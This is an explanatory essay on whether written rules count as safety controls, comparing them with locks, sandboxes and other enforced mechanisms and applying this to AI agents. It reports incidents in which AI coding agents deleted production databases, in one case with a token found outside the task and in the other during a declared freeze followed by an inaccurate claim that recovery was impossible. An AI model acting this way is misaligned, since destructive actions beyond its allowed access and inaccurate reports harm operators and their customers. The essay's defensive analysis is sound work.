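# Rules and controls: whether a policy that leaves an action possible counts as a control in safety engineering

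## Hazards, controls and AI agents: the background

In safety engineering, a control is roughly a measure that lowers the risk of harm from something dangerous, though standards bodies define the word differently. Some measures are physical devices or code, such as a guard that covers a blade or a program that blocks a command. Others are prohibitions, which leave the forbidden act as easy to perform as before. Factories and chemical plants have long faced the question of whether a prohibition alone counts as a control. Software companies now face it too, because they connect language models to systems in which a single command can destroy a business's records.

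Suppose a fitter has opened a steam pipe and is working with her hands inside it. The valve that feeds steam to that part of the pipe must stay shut until she has finished. Her supervisor can forbid anyone to open it by writing the prohibition into the work permit and hanging a sign on the handwheel, but a colleague who misses the sign, or reads it and thinks he knows better, can still turn the wheel. The supervisor can instead chain and padlock the wheel, or bolt a steel plate across the pipe so that turning the wheel sends no steam to the fitter. Either of these measures protects her even if the colleague misses or ignores the sign.

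An AI agent is a language model connected to software that carries out the actions it requests. Suppose a company uses an agent to write and test code, and the agent must not delete the production database, which is the live one that holds customers' records. Programmers use a separate "staging" copy for trials. The company can put "never delete production data" in the agent's written instructions, or it can make sure that no password or key the agent can reach allows it to delete the production database. With the second option, a request to delete the database fails regardless of why the agent made it.

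The database example is based on a real incident. PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms, lost its production database to a coding agent on 24 April 2026, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Jer Crane, describes what happened. The agent, Cursor running the model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment when it hit a credential mismatch. It searched the files it could reach and found a token, a string of characters that gives access to another company's systems. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains. The agent used it to send one command to Railway, the company that hosted the database, which deleted the storage volume holding the production data in nine seconds. The most recent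 usable backup was three months old, and the next morning PocketOS's customers could not find the bookings of people arriving to collect cars.

Written rules were in force throughout. When Crane asked the model for an explanation, it reproduced instructions that included an order never to guess and a ban on destructive or irreversible git commands unless the user asks for them (git is a tool for keeping versions of code). The deletion was a request to a hosting company, not a git command, so the agent arguably broke the intent of the ban but not its wording. Crane calls the model's explanation a confession. It is safer to treat it as more output from the same model, which is fair evidence of which rules were in the instructions but poor evidence of why the deletion happened.

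### Hazard, harm and the hierarchy of controls

A hazard is a source of possible harm, such as the steam behind the valve, a toxic solvent or, for a company that runs an agent, write access to a live database. Harm is the injury or loss itself. Steam in a pipe is a hazard even if it stays there for years and hurts nobody.

A measure can act at different points between hazard and harm. The padlock keeps people from turning the wheel, whereas the change Railway made after the PocketOS deletion acts later. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced that volume deletions made through its API (application programming interface, the channel by which other programs send it commands) could from then on be reversed for 48 hours, as deletions from its website's dashboard already could. An agent with the wrong token can still order the deletion, but the owner now has two days to reverse it. PocketOS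 did not have those two days, but *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab's account from Railway's side, reports that the company has since recovered the data, a better outcome than Crane first feared.

Occupational safety has a standard way of ranking protective measures, the hierarchy of controls. NIOSH's *Hierarchy of Controls* (NIOSH is the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, a research body) puts five levels in order of preference:

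1. Elimination removes the hazard at its source. A plant changes its process so that it no longer uses a toxic chemical.
2. Substitution puts something safer in the hazard's place. A printer switches from solvent-based inks to plant-based ones.
3. Engineering controls keep the hazard from reaching people. An employer installs a barrier or a ventilation system.
4. Administrative controls change working practices so that people meet the hazard less often, for less time or at lower intensity. An employer rotates staff through a job so that no one does it all day.
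5. Personal protective equipment is what the worker wears, such as a respirator or a hard hat.

The reason NIOSH gives for the order is that the top three levels "control exposures without significant human interaction". Administrative controls and protective equipment, by contrast, demand continuing effort from workers and their supervisors, and a respirator protects only the person who wears it correctly and every time. An earlier edition of *Hierarchy of Controls* gave a different reason for preferring engineering controls to the two levels below them, namely that designers intend them to remove the hazard at its source. The two reasons usually point the same way. They are still distinct, and the one about human interaction is the one that bears on prohibitions, since a prohibition does its work only through the person who reads it. (How far measurements support the order is a separate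 matter.)

The argument about rules mostly concerns the third and fourth levels. An administrative control, such as a procedure, training, a sign or a permit, works by changing how people behave. An engineered control is a physical or software mechanism that prevents an action, or its harm, without relying on the choice of whoever is acting. Safety+Health's *The Hierarchy of Controls* gives NIOSH's short version, in which engineering controls isolate people from the hazard and administrative controls "change the way people work". So the sign on the handwheel is administrative and the steel plate across the pipe is engineered. NIOSH drew up the scheme for human workers, so the agent's written instructions don't fit it exactly, but they are plainly closest to the sign.

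NIOSH calls both levels controls. It says that administrative measures can be effective at reducing exposure, and recommends them while an employer is putting better controls in place. NIOSH's training page, also titled *Hierarchy of Controls*, adds that some jobs need a combination of controls. For example, staff who prepare chemotherapy drugs use both a ventilated hood and protective equipment. Anyone who says that a rule is not a control is therefore departing from the profession's ordinary vocabulary and should explain why.

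The line between the two levels is less clear than the list suggests. NIOSH classes "limiting access to hazardous areas or machinery" as an administrative control, but an employer could do that with a notice or a locked door. *Plant Engineering*'s "Implementing a hierarchy of automation safety" applies the levels to an inspection hatch on a machine. Replacing the hatch with fixed sheet metal would eliminate the danger but make maintenance harder. A fixed, shatter-resistant window would let people look in without reaching the mechanism. An interlock, which is a device that blocks a machine function unless a stated condition holds, would let the hatch open only when the machine is safe and keep the machine from running while the hatch is open. The next measures are training, warning labels and lockout/tagout, the procedure by which workers lock and label a machine's energy sources before they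 reach inside. The article classes lockout/tagout as administrative even though a padlock is a physical device, presumably because a person has to remember to fit it.

Engineering controls, the third level, also vary in how much trust they deserve. According to NIOSH, a good engineering control, among other things, prevents users from modifying or interfering with it, needs little action from them, and does not make the job harder. Workers may be tempted to remove a guard that slows them down.

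Software companies have also begun to move from instructions to barriers, sometimes after an accident. Fortune (2025) reported that in July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out an AI agent from Replit, a platform for building software, when it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. (Lemkin later recovered the data, although the agent's output had described this as impossible.) He had declared a "code and action freeze" before the deletion, but this was only an instruction, and evidently nothing in the software enforced it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that such a deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible", and the company introduced an automatic separation between development and production databases. This change limits what an agent in development can reach, so the protection does not depend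 on the agent obeying a freeze.

### How an AI agent acts

A language model without tools only produces text. It becomes an agent through a harness, the software that passes it information and executes its requests. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses "harness" in this sense in its guide to Claude Code, its coding agent. However, Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* uses the word for the instructions and guardrails that the model works under, and treats the tools and the environment as separate parts of the agent.

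Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes the exchange between the harness and the model. The harness sends the model the user's message and a list of tools, each with a name and a description of its inputs. To use a tool, the model outputs a tool call, which is a structured request that the harness run a named function with certain arguments, such as a function that deletes files and the path of one file. The harness runs the function, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. This repeats until the model returns a reply with no tool call or stops for some other reason. Anthropic writes, "The model never runs anything on its own." For a few tools, such as web search, Anthropic's servers run the function instead of the customer's program, but they too use ordinary software outside the model.

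The harness executes the commands that the model proposes. The deletion at PocketOS would have failed if the model had not produced the command, the harness had not run it, or Railway's server had rejected it. The written rules applied only to the model's output, and once the command existed, neither the harness nor the server blocked it. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* says that the harness determines what an agent can actually do. That is nearly right, but when a harness will run any command, much of what the agent can do depends on the systems that receive its commands.

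Written rules for an agent usually go into the system prompt, the standing instructions that the operator places in the model's input. A system prompt can make a forbidden tool call less likely, perhaps much less likely, but it does not change what the harness does if the model makes that call. Crane concludes from his own loss that system prompts are "advisory, not enforcing."

A sandbox, which works on the execution side, is an isolated environment that limits which files, networks and processes an agent's code can reach. OpenAI's *Sandbox* describes the one around Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Its limits apply to the agent's own file editing and to every program the agent starts, such as a test runner. On a programmer's own machine, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex by default has no network access and can write only inside the current workspace; a command that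 needs more has to wait for approval. Under those settings, a command addressed to Railway would not have gone through without approval. With a sandbox, OpenAI says, the user can trust "enforced limits" instead of relying on the agent's intentions alone. OpenAI also calls sandboxing and approvals "different controls that work together", using "control" as broadly as NIOSH does.

### Two senses of "permitted" and of "policy"

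In ordinary speech, "permitted" can mean either that the rules allow an act or that the system will carry it out if someone attempts it. In both examples, the act is permitted only in the second sense. The work permit forbids opening the valve, but the valve's wheel still turns. No rule allowed the PocketOS deletion, but Railway's system performed it.

According to Abdelwahab, the request carried a valid token, so the API ran it just as it would have run one from a deployment script. The token was the broadest of four kinds and gave access to everything in the customer's account. Crane complains that Railway offered no way to narrow a token's powers; Abdelwahab replies, in effect, that narrower tokens existed but that the steps for creating one did not make the choice obvious. Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) reports that PocketOS granted the agent access to Railway through a key,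 whereas Crane says the agent found one in a file unrelated to its task. This difference matters a good deal to the question of what the agent was allowed to do, but it does not affect what the system would carry out, because the server checked the token and had no way to check how the sender got it.

A sandbox can also block an action that the user would allow. For example, a user may be happy for an agent to download a code library, but a sandbox with network access turned off will block the download.

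"Policy" has the same double use. A company's policy against deleting production data is a sentence in a document. OpenAI, by contrast, uses the word for "sandbox policies" that mechanisms in the operating system enforce, and for a network policy that lists the addresses a command may contact and blocks the others. Its "approval policy" combines a mechanism with a judgment. Code enforces the pause, and then a person, or in one setting a second AI agent, decides whether the action goes ahead. Anthropic clearly distinguishes the two uses in its instructions for Claude Code. Customers can write standing project instructions in a file that Claude receives at the start of each session, and Claude treats them as "context, not enforced configuration". Anthropic tells customers to use a hook, which is code that runs before the tool does, if they want to block an action whatever Claude decides.

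Here, a rule is a written policy that forbids an action but leaves it possible for anyone who ignores the policy. The other kind of policy is a set of conditions that code checks before it executes anything. The same wording can serve as either. "No deletions in production" is a rule when it appears in a system prompt. It becomes part of a mechanism if a programmer turns it into a check on every tool call and the harness drops each call that fails. To tell which kind a policy is, one can ask what the system does when the model produces a forbidden request.

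## What counts as a control: the competing definitions

NIOSH counts administrative measures as controls, as do most general standards on risk, several of which explicitly name policies. The mining industry's best-known guide does not count rules as controls. Writers on AI are divided, and one pair of researchers excludes policies but counts system prompts.

### The broad definitions: ISO and NIST

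In the 2018 edition of ISO 31000, its general guidelines on risk management, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines a control as a "measure that maintains and/or modifies risk". *Control*, a glossary entry from the European Union Agency for Railways (ERA), reproduces this definition with ISO's two notes. In one, ISO says that controls include "any process, policy, device, practice, or other conditions and/or actions" that maintain or modify risk. In the other, it acknowledges that controls "may not always exert the intended or assumed modifying effect".

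ISO's definition lists "policy" among controls, so a written prohibition can qualify. But a control must still maintain or modify risk, and a ban that nobody has read does neither. The definition allows for measures that sometimes fail, but not for measures that never work. On a strict reading, a prohibition is a control only if it changes what at least some people do. ISO does not specify how large that change must be or how to determine it.

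Two related standards define a control in nearly the same words. The information security vocabulary ISO/IEC 27000 (ISO/IEC, 2018) uses the older phrase "measure that is modifying risk", which excludes measures that only hold a risk steady. (IEC is the International Electrotechnical Commission, which writes computing standards jointly with ISO.) ISO/IEC 42001 (ISO/IEC, 2023), the standard for managing AI within an organisation, adopts the ISO 31000 definition. It also defines "policy" as the intentions and direction of an organisation "as formally expressed by its top management". A line that a programmer types into an agent's instructions hardly fits that definition. It could still count as a control, because the list of what controls include is open-ended, but as some other "condition" or "action" rather than as a policy.

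Some definitions used by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) are just as broad. One on its glossary page *security control and privacy control*, borrowed from the IT auditors' association ISACA, describes controls as the means of managing risk, "including policies, procedures, guidelines, practices, or organizational structures". NIST's SP 800-53, a catalogue of security and privacy controls, likewise counts both a policy on who may have access and the mechanism that blocks everyone else as controls in the same family. Open Security Architecture's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023*, which matches the catalogue's entries to the AI standard, lists them under access control as AC-01, "Policy and Procedures", and AC-03, "Access Enforcement".

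Other NIST publications use the word for machinery. One defines a control as the mechanism that achieves a purposeful action on a process. In industrial plants, according to NIST's *control*, it is the part of the system that monitors and controls the physical process, including its sensors and actuators. A ban on opening a steam valve is a control in ISACA's sense but not in the industrial sense, so an auditor and a process engineer at the same plant could both cite NIST and still disagree about whether the ban is a control.

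Offshore engineers have used a different definition, based on when a measure acts. The IADC Lexicon, a glossary from the International Association of Drilling Contractors, cites two ISO standards from 2000 that define control of hazards as "limiting the extent and/or duration of a hazardous event to prevent escalation". Under this definition, a water spray that confines a fire counts as control, but a measure that stops the fire from starting does not, however solid it is.

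### ICMM's test for mining companies

The International Council on Mining and Metals (ICMM) is an industry body whose members include most of the large mining companies. ICMM's *Health and Safety Critical Control Management Good Practice Guide* (2015) deals with accidents that can kill, and defines a control as an "act, object (engineered) or system (combination of act and object)" whose purpose is to stop such an accident or limit the damage it does. The guide supplies three questions for deciding doubtful cases:

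1. Is it a human act, an object or a system?
2. Does it prevent or mitigate an unwanted event?
3. Can one specify, observe, measure and audit its performance?

A "no" to any question means the candidate is not a control. ICMM therefore concludes that "procedures, rules and expected practices are not controls", and it also excludes training, supervision, and maintenance and other plans. It accepts that these matter to a safety system, but a management plan may describe controls without being one.

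ICMM also has a practical reason for the exclusion. Its method relies on bowtie diagrams, which put the unwanted event in the middle, its causes on the left, its consequences on the right, and controls on the lines between them. ICMM warns that including every plan and procedure makes the diagram needlessly complex and draws attention away from the controls that directly affect the accident.

ICMM's definition excludes a rule but includes the act of complying with it. The guide is therefore consistent when its example bowtie, on excessive exposure to diesel fumes, lists "'No idling policy' followed" as a control. The policy is a sentence in a document, but drivers follow it by switching their engines off, and an observer can count how often they do so.

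Acts can have performance standards, as machines can. Wolters Kluwer, a publisher of compliance guidance, gives the example of climbing a ladder with three points of contact, which means always keeping two feet and a hand, or two hands and a foot, on it. A site might decide that a 20 per cent deviation from this practice calls for immediate action. ICMM's worked example is an object, the enclosed cab of a mining vehicle. The cab must keep its air pressure high enough to hold fumes out, sound an alarm when the pressure drops, and filter incoming air at better than 99 per cent efficiency. The cab is the control, and staff support it with scheduled maintenance, changing the filter every 1,000 hours.

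ICMM treats some measures that involve a procedure as strong. An appendix gives a rating method from the mining companies BHP Billiton and MMG, with six levels of reliability. Measures that depend on people's skill and judgment reach level 3 at most, which the method treats as inadequate against the most severe events. Engineered measures run from level 4 to level 6. A middle category, "system-based" measures, covers those that people carry out within a managed procedure. These can reach level 5, which is high enough for the most severe events. To reach level 5, a measure needs a documented procedure, set limits on access and authority, trained operators whom the company reassesses, verified results and strict management of changes. A document can therefore be part of a strong control if the company checks what people do with it.

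The definition has spread beyond ICMM's members to the NSW Resources Regulator, which oversees mining in New South Wales and adopted it for evaluating whether mines' health measures work. Rio Tinto's *Risk management standard* has a looser version, in which a control is a process, device, practice or required action that "directly" prevents or mitigates a threat (or enables an opportunity). This list also omits policies. *ICMM updates critical control management guide to strengthen mining safety* (Nkomfe, 2026) reports that a new edition in April 2026 has stronger criteria for identifying and verifying critical controls. The wording discussed here is from 2015.

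ICMM had no reason to consider AI agents in 2015, and its test does not clearly cover them. The definition uses the word "act", but the test's first question specifies a *human* act. A driver who obeys the no-idling policy meets that requirement, but a language model that obeys an instruction not to delete data has performed no human act. It is also debatable whether the model and its instructions together make up an "object" or a "system".

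### Hollnagel's barriers

Erik Hollnagel, a Danish safety researcher, classifies safeguards by how they work. In *Barriers and Accident Prevention* (2004) he distinguishes four kinds of barrier:

- A physical barrier blocks the movement of people, energy or material, as a wall or a machine guard does. It works even if nobody notices it.
- A functional barrier sets a condition that someone must meet before the action can go ahead. Locks, passwords and interlocks are examples.
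- A symbolic barrier is present at the scene but works only if someone perceives and interprets it. Signs and alarms belong here.
- An incorporeal barrier has no physical presence at the scene and depends on what people know. Rules, laws and safety principles are of this kind.

On this scheme a rule is a barrier, which is a concession to those who want to call it a control. But Hollnagel's scheme also brings out what the rule needs in order to work. The steel plate across the steam pipe needs nothing from the colleague who turns the wheel. The sign needs him to look at it and understand it, while the rule has to be in his memory already when he reaches for the valve. (A padlock with a tag on it combines a functional barrier with a symbolic one.)

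The same words can change kind depending on where they appear. "Do not open this valve" is incorporeal in a rule book and symbolic on a notice hung from the wheel. An AI agent's instructions are rather like the notice in that the harness places them in the model's input, so the model does not have to recall them from training. That may well make them more effective than a rule learned once, but they still depend on the model's interpretation.

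### Control as a loop: Leveson's STAMP

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, uses "control" in a sense closer to control theory, the study of how to keep a process within limits. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she sets out an accident model called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), in which safety is a matter of enforcing constraints on how a system behaves. A constraint might be that no steam enters the pipe while the fitter is working on it. A controller, which can be a person, a device or an organisation, keeps the process within the constraint. It needs a model of the process, and feedback about the state of the process to keep that model up to date. Accidents happen when the controls do not enforce the constraints adequately, which can occur even when no component has broken.

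Control of this kind can be social. A regulator that sets limits, inspects plants and fines offenders enforces constraints, and so does a supervisor who forbids a valve to be opened and walks past to check. If the supervisor never checks, he has no way to learn that someone has opened the valve. On Leveson's account, his order is then an attempt at control, but the control loop has no feedback. Controls can take as many forms under STAMP as under ISO's definition, but STAMP requires much more checking and correction.

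In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied methods from this tradition to an AI coding agent used internally by a developer of advanced models. They modelled a generic company from public documents and assumed it already had safeguards, including sandboxes, logging, automated monitoring and human code review. They defined loss of control as a state in which people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the changes that AI makes in time to prevent serious harm.

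They used three methods. In STECA (Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis), analysts look for control loops with missing parts in the plan for a system. In STPA (Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis), they model the system as a hierarchy of controllers and work out how the controllers' actions could become unsafe. In FRAM (Functional Resonance Analysis Method), which Hollnagel devised, they look for danger in the ordinary variation of daily work.

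The STECA analysis found about 50 gaps or inconsistencies in the published arrangements. Developers describe their enforcement mechanisms fairly fully, and most of the problems there concern numbers. For example, a monitoring system may take 30 minutes to respond, but the agent at PocketOS deleted a database in nine seconds. The published record names the access controls, the allowlist of commands, the automated tests and the sandbox, but not who writes the policy behind each of them. Carlucci and colleagues write that "each enforcement loop is only as tight as its policy content". They also found a named authority for expanding an AI system's deployment but none for reducing it.

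These findings cover only what companies publish. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that the missing controllers may exist inside the companies, and that other analysts working from the same documents would plausibly draw the control structure differently. Still, their result complicates the contrast between rules and mechanisms. An allowlist blocks a command without relying on the model to comply, but someone had to write the list, and if nobody reviews it, it can keep blocking commands while protecting the wrong things.

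### Control and oversight of AI

Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, distinguish between control and oversight, which AI laws and standards often treat as the same thing. In their terms, control is "operational rather than policy or governance", acts before or during operation, and aims to prevent failures. Oversight either happens afterwards or belongs to policy and governance, and it aims to detect failures, remedy them or give people reasons to avoid them in future. Oversight can help prevent harm only if it leads to a control. For example, if software alerts a person to an anomaly, the alert is oversight, and the person still needs a way to intervene.

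Control requires either that someone has defined beforehand what the system may do or that a person judges its actions in real time. Engineers can define this for a fuel injector pump, because they know its possible states, but they can rarely do so for a general-purpose agent. Having a person approve each action may not supply real judgment either. Manheim and Homewood warn that such a role can be a "veneer" over an automated process. They also admit that some classifications depend on where one draws the boundary of the system. A human inspector at the end of an automated production line is an overseer if the line is treated as a separate system, but part of the controlled system if the boundary includes both.

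Manheim and Homewood count written instructions to a model as controls, even though they class "policy" as oversight. They treat a system prompt that stops a model from producing unacceptable output as a control strategy put in place beforehand, along with training that has the same effect. If a user gets round the prompt by supplying a different one, they call that "a failure or circumvention of the control", which they distinguish from having had no control at all. Because they separate operating a system from governing it, some rules count as controls and others don't. The sentence in the agent's prompt is a control and the company's data policy is oversight, even if the two have the same wording.

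*AI-GRACE* (Cuneo, Chun and Khanna, 2026) proposes a method for deciding what an organisation must have in place before it deploys an AI agent. The paper notes that ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST use "controls" broadly, to include policies and procedures, but reserves the word for technical mechanisms that enforce boundaries and keep the service running. In its example, a policy restricts access to protected data, and an identity check enforces the restriction when the agent asks for the data. Only the check counts as a control, and the policy goes into a record of obligations under the separate heading of governance.

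Cuneo and colleagues' list of controls includes permissions, isolation, limits on spending or actions, approval workflows, and guardrails, which are filters that inspect a model's inputs, outputs or tool calls. A control in their sense can be unreliable. Guardrails can miss things, so they advise that serious prohibitions also be enforced, where feasible, in a way that does not depend on the agent's interpretation. They illustrate the method with a fictional bank and say its benefits have not been tested yet.

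### Four measures under each definition

The table applies the definitions to a written prohibition, a warning sign, an alarm to which an operator must respond, and a fixed guard. Most authors did not classify these exact cases, so many of the classifications are inferences from their wording. For the two AI frameworks, the fixed guard stands for a software block that the agent cannot remove.

| Definition | Written prohibition | Warning sign | Alarm with operator's response | Fixed guard |
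|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 31000, ISO/IEC 27000 and 42001 | Yes, if it affects risk | Yes, if it affects risk | Yes | Yes |
| NIST, wording from ISACA | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| ISO offshore standards (2000) | No, if it aims at prevention | No, if it aims at prevention | Yes, if the response limits the event | Only if it contains an event under way |
| ICMM (2015) | No, though complying with it can be | Doubtful: an object, but the reader does the preventing | Yes, as a system with measurable performance | Yes, as an object |
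| Rio Tinto | Doubtful: not listed, and its effect is indirect | Doubtful, for the same reason | Yes | Yes |
| Hollnagel (kinds of barrier) | Incorporeal | Symbolic | Symbolic, completed by a human act | Physical |
| Leveson's STAMP | Part of one, if someone checks and corrects | Part of one, on the same condition | Yes: the alarm is feedback, the response a control action | Yes |
| Manheim and Homewood | No as company policy, yes as a system prompt | Probably, if it acts during operation | The alert is oversight, the intervention control | Yes |
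| Cuneo and colleagues | No | No | Yes, if software holds the action until the operator decides | Yes |

Almost every definition counts the fixed guard as a control, and the definitions disagree most about the prohibition. An alarm with a response qualifies under more definitions than one might expect of a measure that relies on a person. It has a defined trigger and a defined act, so one can time the operator and count the misses. (Whether the response deserves much credit in a risk calculation depends on further conditions.) The narrower definitions, then, exclude the prohibition for reasons other than its reliance on people: ICMM because it is a text and not an act, and Cuneo and colleagues because nothing in the software enforces it.

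### What hangs on the choice

The definition of a control affects what an auditor can accept as proof. ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to document all its necessary controls and to justify what it includes and leaves out. Suppose a company lists the policy "no agent may delete production data". A signed copy is excellent evidence that the policy exists, but it doesn't show that the policy is effective. The standard defines effectiveness as the extent to which "planned activities are realized and planned results are achieved", so the auditor would need records of deletion requests and their outcomes. The broad definition of a control is compatible with auditing for either existence or effectiveness, and an auditor who confuses the two could certify the policy as a safeguard after checking only that it exists.

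ICMM's definition makes that mistake harder to make because it excludes the policy from the list of controls. The auditor still reads documents, but for the mining cab these are calibration records, alarm logs and inspection reports, which bear on how the cab performed. Similarly, Cuneo and colleagues require evidence about AI agents to distinguish the agent's own account of an action from the authoritative record of what the system executed. For PocketOS, the text that Crane calls a confession would be the agent's account, and Railway's log of the deletion, if it kept one, would be the authoritative record.

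The choice of definition also affects the diagnosis after an accident. Under Manheim and Homewood's definition, the instructions to the PocketOS agent were a control that failed, whereas under Cuneo and colleagues' definition they were never a control, and the company lacked one at the point where the deletion went through. Someone who accepts the first diagnosis may start by rewriting the prompt, while someone who accepts the second would go straight to the token and the server. Both could still lead to the same repair, since a failed control may need replacing with one of another kind, but the broader definition makes it easier to stop after improving the prompt.

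The difference affects how people interpret a record with no incidents. ICMM warns against treating such a record as evidence that controls are working, because other safeguards may have prevented an incident when one control failed. A prohibition may also have no recorded incidents because nobody has yet had a reason to break it.

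## Locks, tags and interlocks: how machinery standards separate restraint from warning

Machinery regulators have had to decide how a warning compares with a physical restraint. In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which writes and enforces workplace safety regulations, did so in a 1989 rule, 29 CFR 1910.147, which covers maintenance work like the fitter's on her steam pipe. OSHA prefers "lockout", which means putting a padlock on the valve, to "tagout", which means putting a sign on it.

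### The US lockout/tagout rule

OSHA's regulation *The control of hazardous energy (lockout/tagout)* applies when people service a machine that could start unexpectedly or release stored energy. They must cut the machine off from each energy source with an energy-isolating device, such as a circuit breaker or a line valve, then fit a lock or a tag to that device. The regulation defines lockout and tagout in almost the same words. Lockout ensures that the equipment "cannot be operated" until someone removes the lock. Tagout indicates that it "may not be operated" until someone removes the tag, which describes what people are permitted to do rather than what the equipment can do.

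A lock must be strong enough that nobody can remove it without excessive force or unusual techniques, such as cutting it with bolt cutters. A tag's fastener must be about as strong as a nylon cable tie, with an unlocking strength of at least 50 pounds, but that strength only keeps the tag from falling off and doesn't hold the valve in place.

Push buttons and selector switches do not count as energy-isolating devices, because they act on the control circuit and leave the power supply connected. OSHA's *Control of Hazardous Energy Sources (Lockout/Tagout)* (1989), the final rule with the agency's explanation, describes a death involving such a control. A worker was partly inside an asphalt mixer, changing its paddles, when a colleague dusting the control room accidentally hit a toggle switch. The mixer's door closed on the worker's head and killed him. A notice forbidding anyone to close the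 door would not have prevented this, because the colleague did not close it deliberately.

Where an employer uses tags, OSHA requires workers to learn six limitations of them:

1. Tags are essentially warning devices and do not restrain anything as a lock does.
2. Nobody may remove a tag without authorisation from the person responsible for it, and nobody may ever bypass, ignore or defeat one.
3. Tags work only if everyone who is or may be in the area can read and understand them.
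4. The tag and its fastening must withstand the conditions of the workplace.
5. Tags may create a false sense of security, so workers need to understand them as one part of a larger programme.
6. Tags must be attached so securely that they cannot come off by accident.

The second item is an order. OSHA presumably lists it as a limitation because a tag protects no one unless people obey the order not to ignore it.

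### When a tag may replace a lock

An employer may use a tag if the energy-isolating device cannot take a lock, but OSHA interprets "cannot" narrowly. A valve without a hasp still counts as lockable if a padlock can secure a chain or wedge that holds it. A device is exempt only if someone would have to dismantle, rebuild, replace or permanently alter it to make it lockable. OSHA estimated in 1989 that about 90 per cent of electrical disconnects could already take a lock. OSHA (1990) explained in a correction that the exemption lasts only until the equipment is replaced or undergoes major repair, renovation or modification, after which its isolating devices must accept locks.

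An employer who could use a lock may still choose a tag, but must then demonstrate "full employee protection", meaning a level of safety equivalent to lockout. The tag must hang where the lock would have gone, and the employer must comply with every provision on tagout. OSHA also expects additional safety measures and gives four examples, all physical: removing an isolating circuit element, blocking a controlling switch, opening an extra disconnecting device, and taking the handle off a valve. Removing the handle adds physical restraint to the tag's warning, so OSHA in effect accepts a tag in place of a lock only if another measure supplies part of the restraint the lock would have provided. OSHA's shipyard rule, reproduced by FindLaw, calls this combination a "tags-plus system".

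Tagout also requires more of people. Both methods require training and a yearly inspection of the procedure. In a lockout inspection, the inspector reviews responsibilities with the employees who fit the locks. For tagout, this review must also include employees who operate the machine or work near it, because any of them could turn the valve.

### OSHA's reasons, and the case for tags

The choice between locks and tags was the most contested issue in the rulemaking. Opponents of tags told OSHA that tags only warn, get lost or damaged, and can be bypassed easily and carelessly. An Armco Steel employee testified that his company had given up tags because it found they did not prevent accidents on their own. Monsanto, the chemical company, reported that it used tags only where the hazard was relatively low and the worker controlled the energy source, as with a light switch.

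The best evidence for tags came from a company that used only tags and disciplined anyone who violated them. Its employees worked more than 488 million hours between January 1980 and September 1988 with only 130 lost-time accidents. Just one was related to tagout, and only marginally. Heat had passed through a valve that was properly closed and tagged, and there was no second valve to stop it. A padlock would not have prevented the accident. The company's witness argued that safety comes from good procedures, careful training and accountability, whatever the device.

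These impressive figures don't isolate the effect of the tags. One lost-time accident per 3.75 million hours suggests that the company was unusually careful about everything, and the company supplied the record to support its own practice. There was also no comparable company that used locks. OSHA still accepted that some electric utilities and chemical plants had used tagout very effectively. It found that they all had detailed procedures, extensive training, periodic reinforcement of that training, and discipline for both workers and supervisors who broke the rules.

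OSHA thought discipline the most critical of the four. It was also the hardest to write into a regulation. OSHA called the need for discipline the most serious of the limitations that tagout has and lockout does not. Someone must make sure that each tag is in place and stays there, and that nobody overrides it. A lock, once fitted, cannot come off by accident, and an unauthorised person can remove it only by force. OSHA therefore concluded that lockout was the surer method.

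This conclusion rests mainly on how the two devices work, because OSHA had little data comparing them. Some participants said that no figures existed for accidents on tagged-out equipment. A draft study of 339 accidents in Ohio covered locks and tags, but OSHA could not tell from it whether tags had been in use when people were hurt, and declined to draw conclusions. In a federal survey of 833 workers injured while servicing equipment, 653 said that the equipment had not been turned off, so most of those injuries are not evidence of whether a tag would have done worse than a lock.

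The same survey included two people who were hurt after lockout, one because the lock was on the wrong power line and the other because someone had spliced a second line into the wiring beyond the lock. Commenting on such cases, OSHA wrote that locks and tags do not themselves control energy; isolating the equipment does, and the lock only keeps it isolated. A lock on the wrong line therefore does not protect the worker. The United Automobile Workers, a union that favoured a strict rule, supplied details of 72 deaths among its members. It reported inadequate procedures in 50 cases and inadequate training in 49 (the categories overlap), and in 19 cases procedures that were adequate but unenforced.

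Litigation over the rule lasted until 1994. A federal appeals court sent the rule back to OSHA for better reasons in 1991, and the agency responded with *Control of Hazardous Energy Sources (Lockout/Tagout); Supplemental Statement of Reasons* (1993). The court then found the agency's explanations adequate, according to OSHA's *General Motors Corporation*, a later decision in a case against the carmaker. ISHN's *Lockout-tagout rule a success, declares OSHA* reports that, according to the agency's own review, deaths from unexpected activation of machinery had fallen by 20 to 55 per cent in the car and steel industries since 1989, although many employers still did not comply. The review covers isolation, locks, training and inspections together, so it cannot show how much the locks contributed.

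### ISO 12100: design first, instructions last

Lockout is something the owner of a machine does. The manufacturer has choices to make earlier, and ISO 12100, the general standard on designing safe machinery, puts these in order. In its 2010 edition, ISO sets out three steps:

1. *Inherently safe design.* The designer removes the hazard or reduces the risk through the machine itself, for instance by widening a gap so that it cannot crush a hand, or by using a motor too weak to injure anyone.
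2. *Safeguarding and complementary protective measures.* Where a hazard remains, the designer adds guards, light curtains and similar devices. Complementary measures include emergency stops.
3. *Information for use.* The designer tells users about the remaining risk through signs, signals and the manual.

A manufacturer may not substitute the third step for the first two, so a warning label on an unguarded blade does not satisfy the standard if a guard was practicable. ISO puts the steps in this order because built-in measures are likely to remain effective, whereas even well-designed safeguards can fail or be violated, and people might not follow the information. The standard lists procedures, training, supervision and protective equipment separately, as measures the machine's user adds after the designer has finished.

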